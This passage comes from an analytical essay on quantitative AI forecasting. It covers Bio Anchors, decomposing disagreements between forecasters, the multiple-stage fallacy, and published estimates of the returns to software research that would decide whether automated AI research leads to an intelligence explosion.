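The subtractions avoid double-counting cases in which both events happen. The final output was a curve showing, for each year up to 2070, the probability that AI or a disaster had ended business as usual.

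The developers treated intelligence enhancement as extra "research years". In an example from *A9 Math*, AI would have arrived in 2060 without enhancement, but smarter scientists do ten additional years' worth of work by 2050, so it arrives in 2050. The developers counted a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. This assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work, as Solomonoff had also assumed.

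The tool models only timelines. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that enhancement speeds up AI research but not the development of further enhancement, and that the model stops when AI arrives. The model therefore has no feedback loop that could produce an intelligence explosion.

Rayhawk and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that many users assigned less than half of their total probability to their "mainline" story, the one they thought most likely. This is plausible because a story that needs six independent developments, each with an 80% chance, has only a 26% chance overall. A vaguer story, such as "AI arrives before 2070", could still have a probability above 50%.

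### Finding the belief that divides two people

The paper also claims that two users who disagree about AI, whom it calls Bob and Jane, can isolate the beliefs responsible and discuss those. Comparing their entries shows where they differ, but not how much each difference affects the forecast. They could measure that by replacing Bob's entries with Jane's one at a time and seeing how the forecast changes.

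Suppose Jane thinks AI needs 4 more factors of ten in effective compute, and that effective compute grows by one factor of ten a year. She expects AI in 4 years. Bob thinks it needs 9 factors of ten and that growth is only half a factor of ten a year, so he expects it in 18 years.

| Requirement | Growth per year | Years to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jane's 4 | Jane's 1 | 4 |
| Bob's 9 | Jane's 1 | 9 |
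| Jane's 4 | Bob's 0.5 | 8 |
| Bob's 9 | Bob's 0.5 | 18 |

Replacing only Jane's requirement with Bob's adds 5 years to her forecast, and replacing only her growth rate with his adds 4. Together, these account for 9 of the 14 years between the two forecasts. The other 5 come from the interaction of the two beliefs, because Bob's five extra factors of ten take 5 years at Jane's growth rate and 10 years at his.

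The order of the swaps determines which belief those 5 years are attributed to. If the requirement is swapped first, it adds 5 years and the growth rate then adds 9. If the growth rate is swapped first, it adds 4 years and the requirement then adds 10. Averaging over both orders assigns 7.5 years to the requirement and 6.5 to the growth rate. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It works for any number of parameters, although six parameters have 720 possible orders.

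The averages don't show that Bob would revise his forecast more than Jane would. If Jane is right about the requirement, Bob's forecast falls by 10 years, but if Bob is right, Jane's rises by only 5. Suppose they are arguing about whether AI will arrive within ten years. Each question is then a crux for Bob but not for Jane, because he would switch to yes if he accepted either of her numbers, while she would switch to no only if she accepted both of his.

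This assumes that Bob and Jane accept the same equation. If Bob thought that no amount of effective compute would be enough without some new idea, he couldn't express that disagreement by swapping a number in the equation.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a much larger forecast on the same division of a requirement by a growth rate. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, she estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". She defined this as AI with an impact as profound as the industrial revolution's, which she took to mean making the world economy grow about ten times faster.

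Cotra's forecast has four main parts: the computation that training would have needed with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that need, the price of computing, and the amount a project would spend. The Uncertain Future had also compared money, prices and computing needs, but for brain-like AI it held the budget and the required computation constant over time, while Cotra let both change.

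For the 2020 requirement, which nobody could measure, Cotra weighed six hypotheses based on biology:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain as it learns | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like computing power, learning from episodes of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
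| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with episodes of hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with episodes of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor predicts | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra allowed the AI ten times as many because 2020 designs might be less sophisticated than the brain. Training computation is then the operations per second, times the seconds of experience in each training episode, times the number of episodes, which rises with the size of the network. Cotra called the seconds of experience per episode the effective horizon length. It is a property of training, unlike the "time horizon"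 that researchers now use to measure the tasks an AI can complete.

Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on the horizon, the median requirement ranges from about 10^31 operations to about 10^38. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23. She gave almost no probability to requirements below GPT-3's level and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, since a company would probably have trained a transformative system already if so little were enough.

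In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra summarised the 2020 report's result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The report also included more conservative and more aggressive settings. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance by 2036 as 2% on the conservative settings, 18% on the best guess and 45% on the aggressive ones, and the conservative median as 2090. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines, as the title of his post puts it.

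### How much one parameter explains

By early 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the Bio Anchors median of 2050 looked late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that February on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked what had gone wrong. He relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs against data from the research group Epoch AI. Crox mainly examined Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which extends Bio Anchors to include AI that speeds up AI research, but most of his criticisms apply to both models.

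Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's figure was 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and the price of computing were close, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was 200%. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

Cotra based her figure mainly on a single study, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not do so for a system nobody had trained. She wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Alexander argues that AlexNet's level of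 performance was an easy target where researchers had already found most of the savings, and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The swap method gives a rough idea of how much this one parameter matters. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 implies that Cotra and Davidson expected computing power itself to grow 2.8-fold a year. Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve factors of ten, and at constant growth rates the waits would be:

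| Growth in computing power | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years for 12 factors of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 21.6 |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 3.0-fold (Epoch) | 13.1 |
| 3.6-fold (Epoch) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 18.0 |
| 3.6-fold (Epoch) | 3.0-fold (Epoch) | 11.7 |

The two corrections together shorten the wait by 9.9 years. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be applied, the correction to algorithmic progress accounts for 7.4 of those years, or about three-quarters, and the correction to computing power accounts for 2.5. This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model, which spreads the requirement over many factors of ten, but it supports Alexander's view that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones.

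The Epoch data refute an input to Bio Anchors but not its conclusion. The median of 2050 is for the world economy growing ten times faster. That has not happened and could come years after human-level AI, so the median may still prove reasonable. The corrected date of 2030 also depends on the biological anchors, which remain untested. Alexander thinks the anchors' average has held up well but can't tell whether that is due to the method or to luck.

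A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disputed the diagnosis, suggesting that social pressure might have largely determined the forecast date in advance. If Cotra had started with a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter meant motivated reasoning rather than deceit, and noted that Cotra later changed her forecast in the same direction as general opinion, though before ChatGPT caused the largest shift in opinion. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice about the crucial number, because only one suitable study existed, and that her other inputs were roughly right.

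The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that made the forecast earlier, none of which was simply a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The update moved Cotra's median to 2040. According to a summary of it, the changes included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on short horizons, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given earlier dates in 2020.

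The arithmetic supports Alexander's view of where the error came from. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. Using that rate unadjusted in the first row of the table would have shortened the wait from 21.6 years to 18.0. Cotra's own judgement therefore added 3.6 years, less than half of the 8.5 years that the correct figure would have removed. Anyone who trusted the AlexNet study would have made the rest of the error. Nobody can check what Cotra would have done with a better study.

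Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had argued, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave important variables such as algorithmic progress single values instead of distributions. A range for algorithmic progress would have widened the forecast and might have shown how much it depended on a number backed by one study.

### Beliefs that move together

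Even a model with a distribution for every input can combine them incorrectly. The Uncertain Future treated a user's entries as independent, which the developers listed first among its simplifications. In their example, the hardware and brain scanning needed for a working model of the brain both depend on how detailed the model must be. A model that has to include every individual neuron will need more hardware and better scanning than a coarse copy.

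Suppose hardware and neuroscience each have a 50% chance of being good enough by 2040. The chance that both will be is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if the same discovery settles both, so assuming independence can make the estimate too low. When either of two routes would be enough, the same assumption can make the estimate too high. Two independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 50% if they succeed or fail together. The program treated brain-like AI and other AI as independent routes, although both fail if human-level AI is impossible.

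Ignoring correlation also makes extreme dates look too unlikely. Suppose a forecast adds up four delays, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The total has a standard deviation of 10 years if the delays are independent and 20 years if they are perfectly correlated. With normal distributions, the chance that AI arrives at least 20 years before the central date is 2% in the first case and 16% in the second. A user who is unsure whether they are too optimistic about technology in general is closer to the second case, because that optimism would skew all four estimates in the same direction.

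The developers did account for correlation between years within a single variable. In *A8 Math*, the risk of nuclear war in every year depends on one random number, the world's "disaster-proneness", so if the risk in 2010 is higher than the user expected, the risk in 2070 is too. A similar number for the general pace of technology could have linked the other entries, though users would have had to say how strongly it affected each one.

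### Routes that the model leaves out

A decomposition can also omit a way of reaching the outcome. One of Yudkowsky's objections to Bio Anchors was that a new approach to AI could make its estimates of computation irrelevant. He also reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another approach sooner. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique addressed assumptions the report does not make. Alexander judged in 2026 that no such change of approach had occurred, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates because existing methods had produced results faster than Cotra forecast.

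Cotra left 10% for "none of these", meaning that training needs even more computation than the evolution anchor estimates. In that case, the forecast assigns no probability to transformative AI this century, an assumption Cotra called somewhat conservative. This allowance for error in the anchors could therefore make the forecast later but not earlier.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", a way of making almost anything look improbable by listing stages that must all happen, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets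 gave 74%.

Yudkowsky identified three errors people make when they split a forecast into stages. They estimate each stage's probability as it looks today instead of assuming that every earlier stage has gone well. For example, a candidate who has surprised everyone four times is probably stronger than they thought. People also overlook alternative routes to the outcome, so they may treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. Finally, they avoid probabilities near 100%, which matters more as the list gets longer. Ten stages at 90% each give a total of 35%. For the total to reach 80%, each stage would need almost 98%, and few people are comfortable assigning such a high probability ten times.

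Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the estimate had explained, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb their implications, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He still thought the method was good, because businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and it works much better there than guessing the total. Those businesses can usually count the people who complete each step, but there are no such counts for the steps to human-level AI.

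Other people objected to the name. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages at all or making the particular mistakes he listed. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so only the mistakes can be fallacious. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the idea, quotes Yudkowsky as calling the whole approach "a doomed methodology", which is too strong. The same mistakes can also push a probability up, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If five independent routes each have a modest-looking 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one works.

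A simple check for both versions is to split a stage in two, which should leave the total unchanged. A stage with an 80% chance, split evenly, becomes two with about 89% each. If a user's total falls whenever the list gets longer, the result is an artifact of the list's length. The Uncertain Future's developers suggested also estimating the whole directly. If the two answers differ widely, at least one is wrong, though the direct estimate may contain information that the pieces left out.

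The fallacy is a greater danger for The Uncertain Future than for Bio Anchors. The Uncertain Future multiplies the chance of enough hardware by the chance of enough neuroscience without making either conditional on the other. In Bio Anchors, Cotra's anchors are alternatives whose weights add up to 100%, so splitting one in two does not by itself make AI less likely. Her model is more exposed to errors in growth rates, which compound every year.

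## How quickly AI research gets harder

In The Uncertain Future and Bio Anchors, the pace of software research doesn't depend on how good AI has become. It does depend on this once AI does the research. Better AI then supplies more research labour, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more labour than the last. Economists and AI forecasters have expressed the balance between these two effects as a single number, and several of them have tried to measure it.

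### Two early versions

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its problem-solving ability to develop better algorithms or faster computers, becomes somewhat more able as a result, and reinvests the gain. He illustrated what such a process depends on with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Fermi brought *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached the same *k* by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Good's argument had likewise left open the return on each round of improvement and how long each round takes,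 though Yudkowsky did not offer uranium as an analogy for AI.

He then sketched the views that different sides seemed to hold. If *k* is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Most problems need exponentially more work for each step forward, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than a single copy would. If *k* is just above 1, AI joins an economy that already grows exponentially and gradually speeds it up, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view. If *k* is far above 1, an AI quickly improves its own software or acquires more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

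The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the same idea as a ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. This is close to a definition, since some level of recalcitrance will fit any history of progress. It becomes a forecast only when somebody states how both quantities change as intelligence rises. If the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires recalcitrance to fall. In one version that Thorstad cites from the book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

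Bostrom thought a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) much more likely than a slow one (decades or centuries), according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject. This was partly because a new human-level AI could quickly exploit unused resources, such as extra hardware or everything written on the internet. A reader in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of the same chapter, doubted that these would still be unused, because developers would have needed them to reach human level. Later events support this objection, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do research. The reader also found the arguments too qualitative to show how much optimisation power would grow, or why AI should differ from any other software project.

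### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of ideas that states how both quantities change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. In suitable units, it is

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *R*^λ

*S* is software efficiency, or how much useful work a given set of chips can do, and d*S*/d*t* is its rate of change. *R* is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other.

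The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder. Dividing the equation by *S* gives the percentage growth rate on the left and *S*^(−β) × *R*^λ on the right. If the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth rate when β is 1, but it takes two doublings to halve it when β is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* gives

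d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 + λ − β)

up to a constant. This is the equation with the exponent φ again, and φ is now 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β, or in other words if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Solomonoff's generalised model has the same condition, with λ for his *p* and 1 − β for his *q*.

Economists call *r* the returns to research. If research input grows at a steady percentage rate, software efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast, so *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If *r* is 1.2, for example, doubling cumulative research input doubles efficiency 1.2 times. Because greater efficiency increases the number of AI researchers, the workforce then grows by more than the next doubling requires, while at an *r* of 0.8 it grows by less.

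An *r* of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, whereas in Fermi's reactor *k* = 1 gives a constant level and any constant *k* above 1 gives exponential growth.

Under the equation, research can also get harder in one sense while Bostrom's recalcitrance falls. Recalcitrance is research input divided by the rate of change of *S*, which comes to *S*^(β − λ) under full automation. It falls as software improves whenever *r* is above 1, even though each *percentage* improvement takes more work than the one before. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is positive, but the forecast depends on how β compares with λ.

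For a worked example, let β be 1 and let the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation take 4 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last:

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| First doubling, months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tenth doubling, months | 13.9 | 4 | 1.1 |
| All ten doublings, months | 81 | 40 | 23 |

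The equation reaches infinity in month 31 when *r* is 1.2, but never when *r* is 0.8. An outside observer might still need a year or more to tell which case they were in, because the difference builds up slowly and the first three doublings take 10.5 months at 1.2 and 13.9 months at 0.8.

Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it also makes λ equal to *r*. A λ of 1.2 would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, which is hard to believe if they get in each other's way at all. An *r* of 1.2 could instead come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but the lower β halves the change from one doubling to the next on a logarithmic scale, and the ten doublings take 30 months. With the same β and an *r* of 0.8, they take 56 months.

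All this assumes that labour is the only input that matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the threshold for *r* applies only if research labour can replace scarce computing power well enough.

### Estimates of *r*

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that new ideas take more and more research effort in one field after another. Its figures imply an *r* of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI got a median of 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. If *r* were that low for AI research, software progress alone could not drive an intelligence explosion.

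The value of *r* is very different for computer chips. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Chip makers therefore needed eighteen times as much research to keep up the same pace, which is a little over four doublings of research input. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, which makes *r* about 5. So a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with an *r* far above 1. This doesn't show that chips could have driven an explosion, because extra transistors do not do research by themselves and advances in other fields may have contributed.

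Epoch AI's best data on software came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold but too uncertain to rule out a value above it.

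Epoch AI also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, though not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight because, for each of these four fields, it had only an average rate of improvement over several years and measured research input by counting the people who published on the topic.

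Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought built *r* into a fuller forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts from the moment when AI can do all AI research. It has three main inputs: how much research speeds up at that moment, the value of *r*, and how far software is from the best it could ever be. For *r* they used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. They adjusted the historical figure upwards because training efficiency doesn't capture some improvements in what AI can do, and downwards because growing computing power had helped the human researchers.

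They ran a Monte Carlo simulation over these ranges and estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They estimated about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. The 60% differs from the probability that *r* exceeds 1 because a large initial speed-up can deliver three years of progress in one even if research then slows down, while progress may accelerate too gradually to reach that threshold if *r* is only just above 1.

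Later estimates use data on language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used those values to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed it.

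The newest estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07, which is close to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, using staff numbers at leading AI companies as a proxy for the latter. Staff numbers had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since ChatGPT, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.86. Efficiency had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92.

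The figure of 0.92 is a compromise. The feedback loop depends on how much computing it takes to *run* an AI at a given level, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Tadepalli had only one direct estimate of how fast this amount changes, 1.17 a year, inferred from what companies charged for running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Because that estimate covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates of training efficiency. Using the direct estimate alone would have raised *r* to 1.36.

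| Field | Central *r* | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 0.32 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

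Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and none of the software ranges lies entirely below it. In Tadepalli's simulations, *r* exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, but a software intelligence explosion occurred in only 49%, because the model also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

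### What the estimates leave uncertain

The table's six rows overlap, so they contain much less information than six independent measurements would. Two of them use computer vision, and Davidson was also a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, which relies on Ho and Whitfill. The choice of statistical method can also move a field from barely above the threshold to comfortably above it. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson gave a figure of 1.51 from Epoch AI's work on linear programming. A reader pointed out that the median there was 1.08, not 1.51. Kirk-Giannini answered that the intended number was 1.66, a simpler estimate from the same source.

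Research input is the weakest part of the data. A count of staff or authors gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading researcher. If AI companies' recent hires contributed less than earlier ones, so that real research input grew by 0.6 a year instead of 0.86, Tadepalli's *r* would rise from 1.07 to 1.5. Timing can also make the estimate too low. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth equals *r* only after both rates have been steady for some time. When a company suddenly hires faster, the ratio falls below *r* until efficiency growth responds.

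Other errors make *r* look too high. Researchers had far more computing power every year, and a calculation that leaves this out overstates how much of the progress came from their labour. Ho and Whitfill tried correcting for this with data from an AI company. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, extra labour alone has only about a third of the effect, and the returns to labour with a fixed supply of chips drop below 1. Few other modelling choices change the result as much. Ho and Whitfill concluded that more analysis of historical data would not settle the matter, and proposed experiments such as giving research teams randomly assigned computing budgets.

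Even a perfect estimate for human researchers might not apply to AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people. Nobody has observed λ at that scale. One commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* objected that every copy of an AI has the same training and blind spots, whereas each person a company hires brings new ideas.

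Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary star researcher, Ava, whose copies would work on different tasks and could retrain and come up with new ideas of their own. A company that hires people has to accept weaker researchers as it grows, but its thousandth copy of Ava would be as able as the first. The commenter granted that the contributions of a few copies would add up almost in full, but expected a large firm staffed only by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". Both points are plausible. The commenter's implies a lower λ for AI, and so a lower *r*. Kirk-Giannini's implies that the historical estimate of *r* is too low, because headcounts overstate how much good research labour companies have added.

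Data on human research may also become less relevant as a takeoff proceeds. A participant in the discussion of *Evidence that would update me towards a software only fast*, a forum post from January 2026, accepted that late in the process AI research may differ so much from human research that the old data are of very little use. Early on, though, AI systems would probably work much like a large human staff under human managers. If returns were too low for acceleration at that stage, the process might never reach the later one. This is a good reason to keep measuring *r* as AI takes over more of the work, since the newest data will come from conditions closer to full automation.

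### The ceiling on software

The value of *r* does not determine how far software can improve before it reaches the best possible algorithm for a given set of chips. The distance to that ceiling is a separate assumption, and for some questions it matters more than *r* does. The table uses the worked example again, with β at 1 and a first doubling of 4 months:

| Largest possible gain in efficiency | Months to reach it, *r* = 0.8 | Months, *r* = 1 | Months, *r* = 1.2 | Final pace relative to the start, *r* = 1.2 |
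| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold | 16 | 13 | 11 | 1.6 times |
| Thousandfold | 80 | 40 | 23 | 4 times |
| Millionfold | 399 | 80 | 29 | 16 times |

The dispute about *r* hardly matters if software can improve only tenfold, because the outcome is much the same and arrives within about a year either way. If software can improve a millionfold, doing so takes either two and a half years or 33, depending on *r*. People who agree on *r* could therefore still disagree about whether an explosion would be dramatic, because they might disagree about how much software can improve.

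The last column also matters for Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration. With β at 1 and *r* at 1.2, the pace of progress rises with the fifth root of efficiency, so efficiency must improve 100,000-fold before research becomes ten times as fast. At an *r* of 1.9, a 13-fold improvement is enough. So near the bottom of their range for *r*, the tenfold acceleration also depends on a high ceiling on efficiency.

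Nobody has measured the ceiling on software efficiency. In the discussion of their paper, Davidson explained that they had interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. One reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements were possible, and Davidson included an allowance for them to avoid biasing the estimate downwards. Davidson called these figures especially speculative and agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in the simulation. A wider range would make very large explosions more probable, and small ones too if it extended downwards, so the published 20% probability of ten years of progress in one year is less secure than the 60% probability of three years of progress in one.

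### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that none of this amounts to a good case for an intelligence explosion. He criticizes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human average. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its proponents need to show that fast growth would last, not just that it is possible or has happened for a while.

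Most of his reasons concern things that could slow growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest ideas are found first, and the remaining ones are harder to find, even for better researchers. The slowest part of a process also limits growth. If the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits have already made it hard to fit more transistors on a chip, because the parts are approaching the size of atoms and the circuits overheat.

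His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence increases this little as its inputs grow, even exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow much faster than exponentially.

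Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for fast growth. David Chalmers had supposed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. He also argues that Bostrom relies too heavily on plausible scenarios. For example, if scientists copied a human brain into a computer, they could probably improve the copy quickly, but nothing suggests that the improvements would continue until it became superintelligent.

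The research equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, and growth can still accelerate, which partly answers the concern that research gets harder. Thorstad concedes that several of the models he criticises include diminishing returns, but argues that even mild ones would compound over many rounds of improvement. They do compound in the equation, but so does the growth in AI labour. When *r* is 1.2, that growth outweighs the diminishing returns by the same margin in every round. In his own example of chips, where *r* is about 5, research got much harder, but output still grew far faster than the effort that went into it.

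Kirk-Giannini and Davidson give another answer. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The worked example shows how that could be true. With *r* at 0.8, progress slows from the first month, but software still becomes ten times as efficient in 16 months. Thorstad's argument is about growth that continues over many orders of magnitude, so it does little to rule out a tenfold gain.

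Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential improvement, and wrote that nobody had produced a plausible one. One candidate now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It measures the length of the software and research tasks that an AI succeeds at half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. According to Tadepalli, this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 on. That meets Thorstad's challenge as he stated it, but only for some kinds of work, and an AI that handles tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as intelligent. Thorstad is right that an explosion in software efficiency need not be an equally large explosion in intelligence. If each tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same amount to some ability, a millionfold gain adds six times that amount.

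His complaint about Chalmers also applies to every estimate of *r*. The estimates all come from a few years or decades of research, mostly in young fields, and a forecast of ten or twenty doublings assumes that *r* will stay high well beyond that period. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2, with β at 1, and drops by 0.05 after each doubling. It reaches 1 after four doublings, when software is sixteen times as efficient as at the start and research is only about 41% faster, and from then on progress slows.

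## Whether computing power limits faster research

The threshold of *r* = 1 comes from an equation in which researchers are the only input. In practice, AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, usually by training a model and seeing whether it does better. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, but it has to wait for factories to make more chips. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold, most of them might be left waiting for chips to run their experiments.

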